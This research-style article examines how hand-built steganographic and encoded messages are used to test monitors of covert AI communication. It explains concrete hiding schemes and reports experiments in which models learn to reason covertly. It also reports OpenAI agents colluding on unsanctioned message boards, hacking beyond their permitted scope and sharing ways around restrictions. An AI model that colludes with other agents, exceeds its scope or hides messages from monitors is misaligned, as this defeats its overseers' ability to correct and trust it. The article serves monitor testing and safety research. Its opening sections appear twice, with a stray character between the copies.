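# Hand-built steganographic and encoded messages as tests of monitors for covert AI communication

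## What are hand-built covert messages, and what are they supposed to show?

A hand-built covert message is a text in which people, or a current AI model following a rule, have deliberately hidden content. Researchers use these texts to test monitors, which are models, classifiers or people that read AI output and flag suspected hidden content. Reading AI output, including the notes a system writes while working through a problem, is now a common safety measure, but it fails if a system can write about one thing while communicating another. Researchers build the messages themselves because they cannot test monitors on covert messages from systems that do not exist yet.

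The first letters of the words in "Maria emailed everyone twice" spell MEET, but a casual reader sees only a remark about email. In a test, the monitor receives this sentence among others that hide nothing, such as "Maria emailed everyone once", and has to pick out the ones that conceal something, though it does not have to recover the hidden word. The researcher put MEET there, so she already knows the right answer and can score the monitor by comparing its answer with hers.

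### The prisoners' problem

The scenario behind these tests dates from 1984, when the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described two accomplices in widely separated prison cells who can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows the correspondence on condition that he can read all of it. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they have to hide their plans in messages he will read. Simmons's warden agrees because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered message as genuine, so the prisoners also need a way to authenticate what they receive. Tests of AI monitors leave out the forgery and keep the warden's role of reading and judging the messages.

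*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies the prisoner scenario to AI. The two prisoners become a sender and a receiver, and the warden becomes an auditor, which acts as the monitor. The sender and receiver can be two AI agents, or one model that writes a line of reasoning and reads it back a little later.

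The cover text is the innocent-looking text, here the remark about Maria, and the payload is the content hidden in it. Researchers measure the payload in bits where they can. Four letters come to about 19 bits if all 26 are equally likely in each position. The scheme is the rule that turns the payload into text and back, and a key is secret information that the sender and receiver share and the monitor lacks. The Maria sentence has no key, so a monitor that checks first letters can read the payload as easily as the receiver can. If the two prisoners had agreed before their arrest that "Maria" stands for the north gate, that private codebook would be a key, and the monitor could not work out the meaning from that one sentence alone.

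### Ciphers, steganography and compression

People use "secret message" for several things that put quite different demands on a monitor. A cipher makes the content unreadable but doesn't hide that there is a secret. Shifting each letter of MEET three places along the alphabet, for example, gives PHHW. The warden may not know what PHHW means, but he can see that it means something, and on Simmons's terms he would refuse to deliver it. Steganography also hides the existence of the secret, as the Maria sentence tries to do. A sender can easily combine the two by enciphering the payload and then hiding the result.

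Compression is a difficult case because a writer who leaves out everything the intended reader can fill in sometimes produces text that nobody else can understand, perhaps without meaning to hide anything. *The AI robots have a secret message board* (Shapshak, 2026) quotes a mild example from an OpenAI agent that was deciding whether to continue an attack outside its permitted scope: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The meaning is still clear despite the broken grammar, but an outsider would be unable to follow more heavily compressed text with private abbreviations and dropped nouns.

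Whether a monitor should flag such shorthand depends on what the monitor is for. Flagging innocent shorthand is a false alarm if the goal is to find deliberate concealment, but correct if the goal is to find text that people can no longer oversee. If a test mixes compressed messages with disguised ones, no one can interpret its score until that goal is settled.

### Hiding a message and hiding a line of thought

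A payload can also be part of a calculation. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) separate three behaviours that other writers often treat as one. One of their toy problems, a running total that wraps round at three, makes the separation easy to see. If the inputs are 2, 2 and 1, the totals are 2, 1 (because 4 wraps round to 1) and 2.

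In steganographic messaging, the prompt gives the model the values 2, 1, 2, and the model hides them in the formatting of an answer about something else, without computing anything. In encoded reasoning, the model works out the totals itself and writes each one as a code word that means nothing to an outsider, but it doesn't try to make the text look innocent. Steganographic reasoning requires both computing and hiding. The model writes what appears to be an ordinary answer to an unrelated question, records each total in the formatting of that answer, and reads its own last mark to work out the next total.

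Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning may produce identical text. A model that computes all the totals internally and then copies them into the formatting has only sent a message. To tell the two apart, Schulz and colleagues corrupted one recorded value and checked whether the error carried into later ones. A monitor that has only the text cannot make this distinction. The distinction still matters when choosing stand-ins, because models learned messaging and encoded reasoning far more readily than steganographic reasoning. A collection of planted messages may therefore represent the easier threat well and the harder one poorly.

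The literature has no settled terminology. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" as synonyms, so a claim that models can do one may rest on an experiment that tested the other.

### What it would mean for a message to be secure

How well hidden is a message? The usual mathematical answer is due to the cryptographer Christian Cachin, who proposed it in 1998. He treated the warden's job as a choice between two hypotheses: this text came from the ordinary supply of innocent texts, or it came from the supply of texts with something hidden inside. Write P_cover for the probabilities with which innocent texts occur and P_stego for the probabilities with which texts carrying a payload occur. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) gives the definition in this form: a scheme is ε-secure, against a warden who only reads, if

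D(P_cover || P_stego) ≤ ε

and it is perfectly secure if ε is zero.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) writes it out as a sum over all possible texts x:

D(P_cover || P_stego) = Σ P_cover(x) · log [ P_cover(x) / P_stego(x) ]

For each text, one divides its probability in the innocent supply by its probability in the other and takes the logarithm, then averages the results over innocent texts.

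Suppose that ordinary letters open with "Hi" half the time and "Hello" half the time, and that a prisoner uses the greeting to carry one bit. His payload makes him write "Hi" in three letters out of four. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is ½ × log(0.5/0.75) + ½ × log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. That is the average evidence that one innocent letter gives a fully informed warden that it is innocent. Fifty independent letters yield about ten bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly a thousand to one. If the prisoner first scrambles his payload with a shared key, so that "Hi" and "Hello" come out equally often, as they do in ordinary letters, the divergence is zero and the greetings give the warden no evidence however many letters he collects.

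A second common, less demanding definition requires only that no warden with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing, where the margin that counts as noticeable shrinks as the key grows longer. Under either definition, a good enough scheme defeats any monitor that looks at the text alone, which limits what any test of such monitors can show.

The definition also requires P_cover, which is hard to obtain for AI systems. Anwar and colleagues point out that obtaining it for a model's reasoning is circular, because anyone collecting a sample of innocent reasoning must first filter out the reasoning that hides something, which nobody knows how to do. Ordinary reasoning also varies a good deal between models and training methods, so a sample from one system may be a poor guide to another.

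### Why researchers plant their own

Real covert messages between AI agents would be better tests than hand-built ones. Whether any exist became harder to answer in 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had been passing each other messages without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, concerns an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to their tasks and ways around their restrictions. Much of this took place on a small German volunteer wiki. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites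 for unauthorized comms* presents a review of six sets of findings by the news agency Reuters. The counts differed and Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to said there were more than ten further sites.

These messages were covert in the sense that the agents left them where their developers did not expect any, but their wording was not disguised. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes a notice that anyone who came across it could read. In it, one agent warns the others that somebody is deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order and tells them where to look if the page vanishes.

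I would place one case between plain text and steganography in Cachin's sense. Antipov (2026) reported in *Zenity* that the security company of that name had found a further thousand messages from OpenAI agents inside web addresses. He filed the story under Base64, a public standard for writing data as letters and digits. Base64 uses no key, and free software decodes it instantly. But web addresses are full of meaningless-looking strings, so a Base64 string attracts less notice there than it would in a letter.

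ఉ

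## What are hand-built covert messages, and what are they supposed to show?

A hand-built covert message is a text in which people, or a current AI model following some rule, have deliberately hidden content. Researchers use these texts to test monitors, which are models, classifiers or people that read AI output and flag whatever they suspect of carrying hidden content. Reading what AI systems write, including the notes they produce while working through a problem, has become a common safety measure, but it stops working if a system can write about one thing while communicating another. Researchers build their own covert messages because they cannot test monitors on messages from systems that do not exist yet.

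The first letters of the words in "Maria emailed everyone twice" spell MEET, but a casual reader sees only a remark about email. In a test, the monitor receives this sentence mixed with others that contain no hidden message, such as "Maria emailed everyone once." It has to identify which sentences contain a hidden message, but it doesn't have to decode them. Because the researcher hid the word herself, she already knows the right answer and can check the monitor's answer against it.

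### The prisoners' problem

The scenario behind these tests comes from the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who in 1984 described two accomplices in widely separated cells who can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this on condition that he can read everything. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they must hide their plans in messages he will read. The warden agrees because he hopes to pass off a forged or altered message as genuine, so the prisoners also need a way to authenticate what they receive. Tests of AI monitors keep the warden's role of reading and judging messages but leave out the forgery.

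*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) applies the scenario to AI. One prisoner becomes the sender, the other becomes the receiver, and the warden becomes an auditor, which serves as the monitor. The sender and receiver can be two AI agents, or a single model that writes a line of reasoning and reads it back a little later.

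The innocent-looking text, here the remark about Maria, is the cover text, and the hidden content is the payload. Researchers measure the payload in bits where they can. Four letters come to about 19 bits if all 26 letters are equally likely in each position. The scheme is the rule that turns the payload into text and back again. A key is secret information that the sender and receiver share and the monitor lacks. The Maria sentence has no key, so a monitor that checks first letters can read it as easily as the receiver can. If the two prisoners had agreed before their arrest that "Maria" stands for the north gate, that private codebook would be a key, and the monitor could not work it out from this sentence alone.

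### Ciphers, steganography and compression

People use "secret message" for several things that place different demands on a monitor. A cipher makes the content unreadable but doesn't hide that there is a secret. Shifting each letter of MEET three places along the alphabet, for example, gives PHHW. The warden may not know what PHHW means, but he can see that it means something, and on Simmons's terms he would refuse to deliver it. Steganography also hides the existence of the secret, which is the aim of the Maria sentence. A sender can easily combine the two by enciphering the payload and then hiding the result.

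Compressed messages are hard to classify as covert because a writer who leaves out everything the intended reader can fill in can make the text opaque to others without meaning to hide anything. *The AI robots have a secret message board* (Shapshak, 2026) quotes a mild example from an OpenAI agent that was deciding whether to continue an attack outside its permitted scope: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The message is ungrammatical but still understandable. If the agent had compressed it further, with private abbreviations and dropped nouns, an outsider would not be able to follow it.

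Whether a monitor should flag such shorthand depends on what the monitor is for. Flagging innocent shorthand is a false alarm if the goal is to find deliberate concealment, but correct if the goal is to find text that people can no longer oversee. If a test mixes compressed messages with disguised ones, nobody can interpret its score until that goal is settled.

### Hiding a message and hiding a line of thought

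A payload can also be part of a calculation. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) distinguish three behaviours that other writers often conflate. One of their toy problems, a running total that wraps round at three, shows the distinction clearly. If the inputs are 2, 2 and 1, the totals are 2, 1 (because 4 wraps round to 1) and 2.

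In steganographic messaging, the prompt gives the model the values 2, 1, 2, and the model hides them in the formatting of an answer about something else, without computing anything. In encoded reasoning, the model works out the totals itself and writes each one as a code word that means nothing to an outsider, without trying to make the text look innocent. Steganographic reasoning requires the model to both compute the totals and hide them. The model writes what appears to be an ordinary answer to an unrelated question, records each total in the formatting of that answer, and reads back the last total to work out the next.

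Steganographic messaging and steganographic reasoning can produce exactly the same text. A model that computes all the totals internally and then copies them into the formatting has only sent a message. To find out which was happening, Schulz and colleagues corrupted one recorded value and checked whether the error carried forward into the later ones. A monitor that has only the text cannot make this distinction. The distinction still matters when choosing stand-ins, because models learned messaging and encoded reasoning far more readily than steganographic reasoning. A collection of planted messages may therefore represent messaging well but steganographic reasoning poorly.

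Terminology in the literature is not settled. Anwar and colleagues treat "steganographic reasoning" and "encoded reasoning" as synonyms, so a claim that models can do one may rest on an experiment that tested the other.

### What it would mean for a message to be secure

The usual mathematical measure of how well a scheme hides its messages is due to the cryptographer Christian Cachin, who proposed it in 1998. He treated the warden's job as a choice between two hypotheses: this text came from the ordinary supply of innocent texts, or it came from the supply of texts with something hidden inside. Write P_cover for the probabilities with which innocent texts occur and P_stego for the probabilities with which texts carrying a payload occur. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) gives the definition in this form: a scheme is ε-secure, against a warden who only reads, if

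D(P_cover || P_stego) ≤ ε

and it is perfectly secure if ε is zero.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also known as relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) writes it out as a sum over all possible texts x:

D(P_cover || P_stego) = Σ P_cover(x) · log [ P_cover(x) / P_stego(x) ]

One divides each text's probability in the innocent supply by its probability in the other supply, takes the logarithm, and averages the results over innocent texts.

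Suppose ordinary letters open with "Hi" half the time and "Hello" half the time, and a prisoner uses the greeting to carry one bit. His payload makes him write "Hi" in three letters out of four. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is ½ × log(0.5/0.75) + ½ × log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.21 bits. This is the average evidence of innocence that one innocent letter gives a warden who knows both sets of probabilities. One letter is weak evidence, but fifty independent ones yield about ten bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly a thousand to one. Now suppose the prisoner first scrambles his payload with a shared key, so that "Hi" and "Hello" come out equally often. The two sets of probabilities are then identical, so the divergence is zero and the greetings give the warden no evidence however many letters he collects.

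A second common definition requires only that no warden with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing, where the advantage that counts as noticeable shrinks as the key gets longer. A scheme that meets either definition defeats any realistic monitor that looks only at the text, which limits what a test of such monitors can show.

Cachin's definition also requires P_cover, the distribution of innocent messages, which is hard to obtain for AI systems. Anwar and colleagues point out that estimating it for a model's reasoning is circular, because collecting a sample of innocent reasoning requires first excluding any reasoning that hides something, and nobody yet knows how to do that. Ordinary reasoning also varies a good deal between models and training methods, so a sample from one system may be a poor guide to another.

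### Why researchers plant their own

Real covert messages would be better than hand-built ones. Whether any exist became a more complicated question in 2026, when the public learned that AI agents had been passing each other messages without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covers an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a repository of open-source AI software. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a small German volunteer wiki, where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers and ways around their restrictions. The Standard's *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* contains a Reuters review of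 six sets of findings. The counts differed, and Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to had found more than ten further sites.

These messages were covert in the sense that the agents left them where their developers had not meant them to write, but the wording was not disguised. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes a notice that anyone who came across it could read. In it, one agent warns the others that somebody seems to be deleting wiki pages in alphabetical order, and tells them where to look if the page vanishes.

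One case is harder to classify. Antipov (2026) reported in *Zenity* that the security company of the same name had found another thousand messages from OpenAI agents inside web addresses. The story is tagged Base64, a public standard for writing data as letters and digits. Base64 uses no key, and free software decodes it instantly. But web addresses often contain meaningless-looking strings, so one more attracts less notice there than in a letter.

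The claim that no real examples exist therefore needs narrow wording. Covert messages between AI agents do exist, but steganographic reasoning had not been found in any production model when Schulz and colleagues wrote in September 2026. There are also no examples from systems more capable than today's, because those systems are not available. Laboratory demonstrations do not supply the missing examples. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يبتكر طرقًا لإخفاء المعلومات داخل الصور دون اتفاق مسبق* (2026), an Arabic-language news report, describes current models hiding text in pictures, but the experimenters had told them to do it and stressed that the results do not prove that models start such communication on their own.

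The lack of examples isn't very reassuring either. According to The Standard, many of the investigators traced the agents by finding identical strings of data or the same usernames on different sites. That method works on messages that nobody tried to disguise, but it would probably miss one that looked like an ordinary wiki edit.

Even a suspicious text from a real system is of limited use for scoring monitors. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage of strangely worded reasoning from o3, an OpenAI model, and say it is unclear whether the word choice is harmless or an attempt at encoding. If a monitor flagged the passage, nobody could tell whether the flag was correct.

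The same difficulty rules out measuring a monitor's recall on real transcripts. Recall is the share of messages with a payload that the monitor flags. If a monitor reads 10,000 real transcripts and flags 40, of which reviewers confirm 30, its recall could be 30 out of 31 or 30 out of 3,000, because nobody has counted the messages it missed. A researcher who plants 200 messages knows the total, so if the monitor flags 150, its recall on those messages is 75 per cent.

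### From the test to the threat

That 75 per cent describes the planted messages. People who run such tests usually care about other messages, and they get from one to the other by an argument that papers seldom spell out:

1. The monitor catches these hand-built messages.
2. These messages resemble the ones that future systems would produce, in the respects that matter for catching them.
3. So the monitor will catch those as well.

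An experiment can establish that a monitor catches the planted messages, but people dispute how closely those messages resemble ones an AI would produce on its own. There is some reason to think they are similar, since any message hidden in text has to alter some feature of the text, and people have already thought of many such features. But researchers choose schemes partly for convenience. Schulz and colleagues needed schemes that a program could apply to existing text, which ruled out every scheme that rewords the answer, including the first-letter trick. As a safeguard, they also let models design their own schemes, but they acknowledge that there may be easily learned schemes they did not think of.

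Anwar and colleagues object to the more general assumption that hidden content will look odd. They argue that text with hidden content can look entirely normal, and that odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. If they are right, a monitor may do well on clumsy planted messages because they look odd, which would not help it detect skilful ones.

Some uses of the tests do not need the resemblance. A developer who wants to know whether a monitor notices Base64 in web addresses can plant some and check, because that scheme is already in use. Testing whether a monitor would catch unknown schemes does need the resemblance, and which similarities matter depends on how the monitor works. A monitor that only reads first letters would get a perfect score on a test made up entirely of first-letter messages like the sentence about Maria, but it would miss the same word spelled out in last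 letters.

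## What kinds of hidden message can people and current models build?

A sender can hide a message in any choice a writer makes, from the spacing between words to the subject of a sentence. Researchers group methods by the feature of the text that holds the hidden message, because that feature largely determines how many bits the text can carry and what traces the hiding leaves. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 published methods and divides them first by whether the sender edits an existing text or generates a new one. Edited texts carry fewer hidden bits, because a finished text has few places where a change would go unnoticed.

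### Ciphers and codewords

ROT-13, a substitution cipher that moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turns MEET into ZRRG. The encoded text carries as much information as the original, at most 4.7 bits per letter. Readers notice it at once, and a program can detect it by counting letters, because R appears as often as E does in ordinary English.

Codewords replace whole words instead. Schulz and colleagues used five, including "marinade" and "overshadow", to stand for the numbers 0 to 4, so each word carries about 2.3 bits. They took the idea from words that kept recurring in o3's reasoning. A row of these words above a maths answer is as easy to notice as the string ZRRG.

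People can apply a cipher by rule, but current models have trouble reasoning in one. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) reports that none of the open models tested could reason coherently in ROT-13 from a prompt alone. A model with 70 billion parameters could do so only after fine-tuning (further training on examples). Karpov (2026), in *NEST*, cites a broader experiment with 28 ciphers and ten models, in which models lost accuracy when they reasoned in any but trivial ciphers.

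### Formatting

Capitals, spaces, line breaks and bold type can all hide a message in a text without changing its words. Schulz and colleagues built six such schemes, three that record a value in each word or gap and three that record one in each sentence. In "The train covers 120 km", a bold "The" stands for 1, a plain "train" for 0 and an italic "covers" for 2. With five styles, each word carries about 2.3 bits, so a hundred-word answer could hold about 230 bits. If the scheme formats whole sentences instead, and the answer has five of them, it could hold only about 12 bits.

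The trace is in the layout, so copying the answer into a plain-text file often erases both the trace and the message. A monitor reading for meaning would probably miss double spaces, but a simple program can count them. Karpov also tried zero-width characters, which people cannot see on the screen but software can easily find by listing the characters in a file.

### First letters and word choice

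If the first letter of each sentence encodes the hidden message, each sentence can hold at most 4.7 bits. Karpov used ten letters to stand for the ten digits, which gives 3.3 bits per sentence. Swapping synonyms hides one bit wherever two words would work equally well, but such places are scarce. *Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) cites an older editing method that hid two bits per tweet.

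These schemes constrain the wording, so they leave slightly forced phrases or an unusual mix of words. A monitor may react to that awkwardness rather than to the payload. The schemes are also fragile, and *Synchronized Logit Steering* (2026) points out that a paraphrase can destroy this sort of message while keeping the text's apparent meaning.

A model told to use one encoding scheme may put the message in a different pattern. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three of the smaller commercial models six encoding rules, from Base64 to sentence initials, and collected 7,200 texts. In 706 of them, a program could reconstruct the message from a pattern the instructions had not specified, usually the lengths of words or their first letters. Some texts written under the binary rule contained no row of ones and zeros, and instead used words with an odd number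 of letters for 1 and words with an even number for 0. The letter "s" is 01110011 in the standard computer code for text, so eight words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters encode it.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, wrote 675 of the 706 texts. Tailor and colleagues added the checks for these patterns after looking at the texts, so they may have missed others. But the patterns are unlikely to be coincidental, because they found none when they ran the same checks on 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

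Researchers who build a test set by prompting models may therefore put a text in the wrong scheme family if they label it with the rule in the prompt. Asking a model to decode the text is not a reliable check either. The decoding models missed 168 messages that a program could extract. They also reported messages that were no longer there. When Tailor and colleagues changed one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original message for 44 of them, presumably because it guessed the more likely word.

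### Choosing words by a model's probabilities

A sender can hide far more data by generating a new text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program normally picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. The sender uses the payload bits to make the pick instead.

Suppose only three tokens can come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the sender gives them the codes 0, 10 and 11. The program reads the next bits of the payload and writes the token whose code they match, so the payload 010110 produces the first token, the second, the third and then the first again. If the sender has encrypted the payload, its bits behave like coin flips, so the code 0 comes up half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. These frequencies match the model's own probabilities,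 so the divergence defined in the previous section is zero. Each token carries 1.5 bits on average.

Now suppose that the model's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The coin flips have not changed, so the tokens still appear with frequencies 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The divergence per token is

0.6 · log(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 · log(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.105 bits

with logarithms to base 2. The rarest token now appears two and a half times as often as it should. A hundred tokens like this would give a warden who knows the model's probabilities about ten bits of evidence.

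Codes of this kind, which give likelier tokens shorter codes, are called Huffman codes. Other researchers had already used them to hide text when Dai and Cai (2019), in *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, measured the divergence they cause, using 2,000 next-token choices from the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Huffman codes caused an average divergence of 0.12 bits per token, compared with 0.7 bits for an older method that split the vocabulary at random into eight equal bins and used three payload bits to pick the bin.

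That average included a cluster of choices where the divergence was close to a full bit. After "It is on top", the next word is almost certainly "of", and a sender who lets a coin flip decide will write something else half the time. Dai and Cai's remedy was to calculate the divergence before each token and hide nothing when it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.05 bits, the sender in the example would use the first set of probabilities and skip the second. The receiver runs the same model with the same threshold, and so knows which tokens to ignore. Skipping tokens means that the same payload needs a longer text. Dai and Cai also conceded that any meaningful guarantee for a whole text would need very small thresholds, and therefore many tokens whose probabilities happen to suit the codes.

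Ziegler and colleagues avoided the mismatch by using arithmetic coding, a compression method, in reverse. They treat the whole payload as one binary fraction between 0 and 1 and give each token a share of that range equal to its probability. In the second example, the first token gets 0 to 0.6, the second 0.6 to 0.9 and the third 0.9 to 1. A payload that starts 101 is the fraction 0.625, so the program writes the second token. It then divides that token's range in proportion to the probabilities for the next token, and continues until the text identifies the payload. A random fraction lands in the first token's range 60 per cent of the time, so the tokens keep their proper frequencies. The capacity falls from the Huffman code's 1.5 bits per token to about 1.3, which is all the uncertainty in the model's choice. The extra 0.2 bits came from using the rare token too often.

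With a larger GPT-2, Ziegler and colleagues measured a divergence of 4 × 10⁻⁸ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This figure is not directly comparable with Dai and Cai's, because the two papers took the divergence in opposite directions. In Ziegler and colleagues' direction, the 0.105 in the example would be 0.133. The sentences matched GPT-2's unaltered output most closely at around four bits per word. Human judges failed to distinguish them from human-written sentences only at one bit per word, because GPT-2's unaltered output was itself not very convincing.

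Imitating model-written text would be a serious weakness for a prisoner writing to a friend, but it matters less for an AI system, whose monitor expects to read such text. The methods have also improved statistically since 2019. Yan and colleagues list several, the earliest from 2023, that leave the model's probabilities exactly unchanged at every token. The remaining difficulties are largely practical. For example, the receiver's software may split the text into different tokens from the sender's.

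In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) gave up the exact statistics for simplicity and capacity. Their program records how highly a language model ranks each token of the secret text among the possible continuations. It then prompts the model to write about something else and picks tokens with the same sequence of ranks. If the secret text opens with the model's first choice, then its 69th and then its 77th, so does the cover text. A receiver with the same model and the secret prompt can reverse the steps. In one example, the program turned a political critique of Julius Caesar into a recipe for roast boar with the same number of tokens. A model with eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, was enough.

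Ziegler and colleagues had already hidden messages in cover texts of comparable length, so the gain is smaller than the title suggests. The rank method also makes cover texts less probable on average than the texts hidden in them. After "Gaius Julius", a model gives "Caesar" a probability of more than 95 per cent, but the cover text gets that word only if the secret text's word at the same position was also the model's first choice. In one magazine article, that happened about 40 per cent of the time. The difference in probability helps someone who has both texts work out which is the original. A monitor has only one text, and the cover texts that Norelli and Bronstein compared with a thousand Reddit posts fell within the range of the real posts. If the model cannot predict the secret text, as with a random string, the cover text is gibberish.

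In all these methods, a program outside the model selects the tokens. A person with access to a model's probabilities can build hidden messages this way, but that is not evidence that a model could do the same while it writes. The messages that models have hidden by themselves are much smaller. Karpov's review of earlier work reports about 4.6 bits (roughly a single letter) in one experiment and up to 32 bits in another.

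### Codebooks and shorthand

With a meaning-level codebook, a sentence's topic carries the payload. If sender and receiver agree on eight harmless topics and let each stand for an instruction, mentioning one of them conveys three bits, however long the sentence is. The instruction can be elaborate because the text only has to select it. Capacity is low, but the wording need not show any trace of the message. A monitor could detect a topic that doesn't belong in the conversation or, over many messages, a link between the topics and what the receiver does next.

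Some models have developed something close to this without a codebook. Karpov uses "dog-whistling" for legible text that conveys a leaning through its tone, and cites a model that learned to reason in a more negative or questioning way about an English applicant. Karpov does not count this as steganography, since the text means roughly what it appears to mean. Such text would be hard to include in a test set, because nobody can say exactly where the payload starts.

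Shorthand conveys the same message in fewer characters. "Meet at the north gate at nine, when the guards change" might become "N gate 9, grd chg". People immediately recognize shorthand by its missing words. According to Karpov, METR found in 2025 that prompting models to reason in "caveman" language was a weak way to get past monitors.

Compression is more useful as a preparatory step. Ziegler and colleagues first ran their coding method over the secret message to remove whatever the language model could predict, then hid the remaining bits. This matters most for schemes that can hide only a few bits, because ordinary computer text uses eight bits per letter and a sender who skips compression wastes most of the available space.

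### Which of these can models learn?

The experiments by Schulz and colleagues show most fully what models can do unaided. They used eight schemes: the six formatting schemes, the undisguised codewords, and a seventh cover that works only for the knapsack problem, in which the model has to fill a bag without exceeding a weight limit. The model lists several possible packings and then picks the best. The choice of which packings to try is arbitrary, so the model can record a 1 by including the first item or a 0 by leaving it out.

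Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' private reasoning, so the models could work things out only in the visible answer. A monitor, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, read each answer and rated from 1 to 10 how strongly it suspected that some part served a purpose unrelated to the question. The researchers counted scores of 3 or below as covert. At least 94 per cent of scores for unaltered answers fell in that range, but none did for answers that began with codewords or unrelated words. Most of the formatting schemes scored about as low as unaltered text. The exception was a scheme that inserted remarks such as "Hmm." between sentences, which the monitor usually flagged. The monitor had no information about the schemes, so a low score means only that the answer looked normal to a reader who didn't know about them.

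They then tried three ways of getting models to use the schemes.

The first was in-context learning, in which the prompt explains the scheme and gives worked examples. Several of the eight leading models could accurately and covertly hide values they were given. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 87 per cent of values right with one sentence-level scheme, at an average suspicion score of 1.2. When the models also had to compute the values, almost no combination of model and scheme was both accurate and covert. The first few values were right and the rest were guesses, which suggests that the models worked out a few steps internally, copied them into the formatting and then lost track.

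The second was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct and unsuspicious answers. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps, its accuracy on steganographic reasoning was still 69 per cent, where guessing gives 50. When the model could invent its own scheme, it reached 99 per cent on messaging but only 54 to 59 per cent on steganographic reasoning.

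The third was fine-tuning on finished examples, so that the model does not have to discover the behaviour itself. Schulz and colleagues used the running-total task from the previous section and a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and the model tracks it through a series of moves. A model can compute a running total internally, but theory suggests that it has to write down its progress in the shell game if the game is long enough. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to encode 95 per cent of values correctly.

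| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
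| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not run | not run |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven cases and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning never needed more than 200 steps. I think two of the five failures of steganographic reasoning are weak evidence. Schulz and colleagues stopped the runs for Inkling, and for Qwen on the shell game, after twice the steps that messaging had taken, and no model in the table learned steganographic reasoning that quickly. Inkling is by far the largest of the six models, so the suggestion that the gap persists at larger scale rests on a run that may have been too short for the model to learn.

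The knapsack task was the exception under all three methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given only a prompt, recorded all 24 steps of a hidden computation correctly and got the final answer right 92 per cent of the time. Without writing anything down, it scored 46 per cent, no better than guessing. The other eight prompted models failed, but Qwen reached 100 per cent after about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model learned to keep the hidden record even when the reward depended only on the final answer.

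Schulz and colleagues suspect that models usually struggle because they must read the last hidden value, compute the next, encode it and write a sensible answer all at once. If the answer is an arbitrary list of packings, the model doesn't have to work out what to write, which would leave more capacity for the other steps. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the places to watch are arbitrary choices in ordinary work, such as the names an AI agent gives to variables in a program.

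Schulz and colleagues also tried to reproduce the main earlier evidence that prompted models can reason covertly. In 2025 Zolkowski and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when told to encode it in the first letters of its sentences (75.6 per cent correct against 72.1). GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so Schulz and colleagues used seven models of similar ability. The encoding instructions explained the hidden task more fully than the baseline prompt did, and adding the same explanation to the baseline removed much of the advantage. Two models kept a gain of about four to five points, but the first letters of their sentences matched the hidden states no better than chance, so the gain did not come from reading a hidden record.

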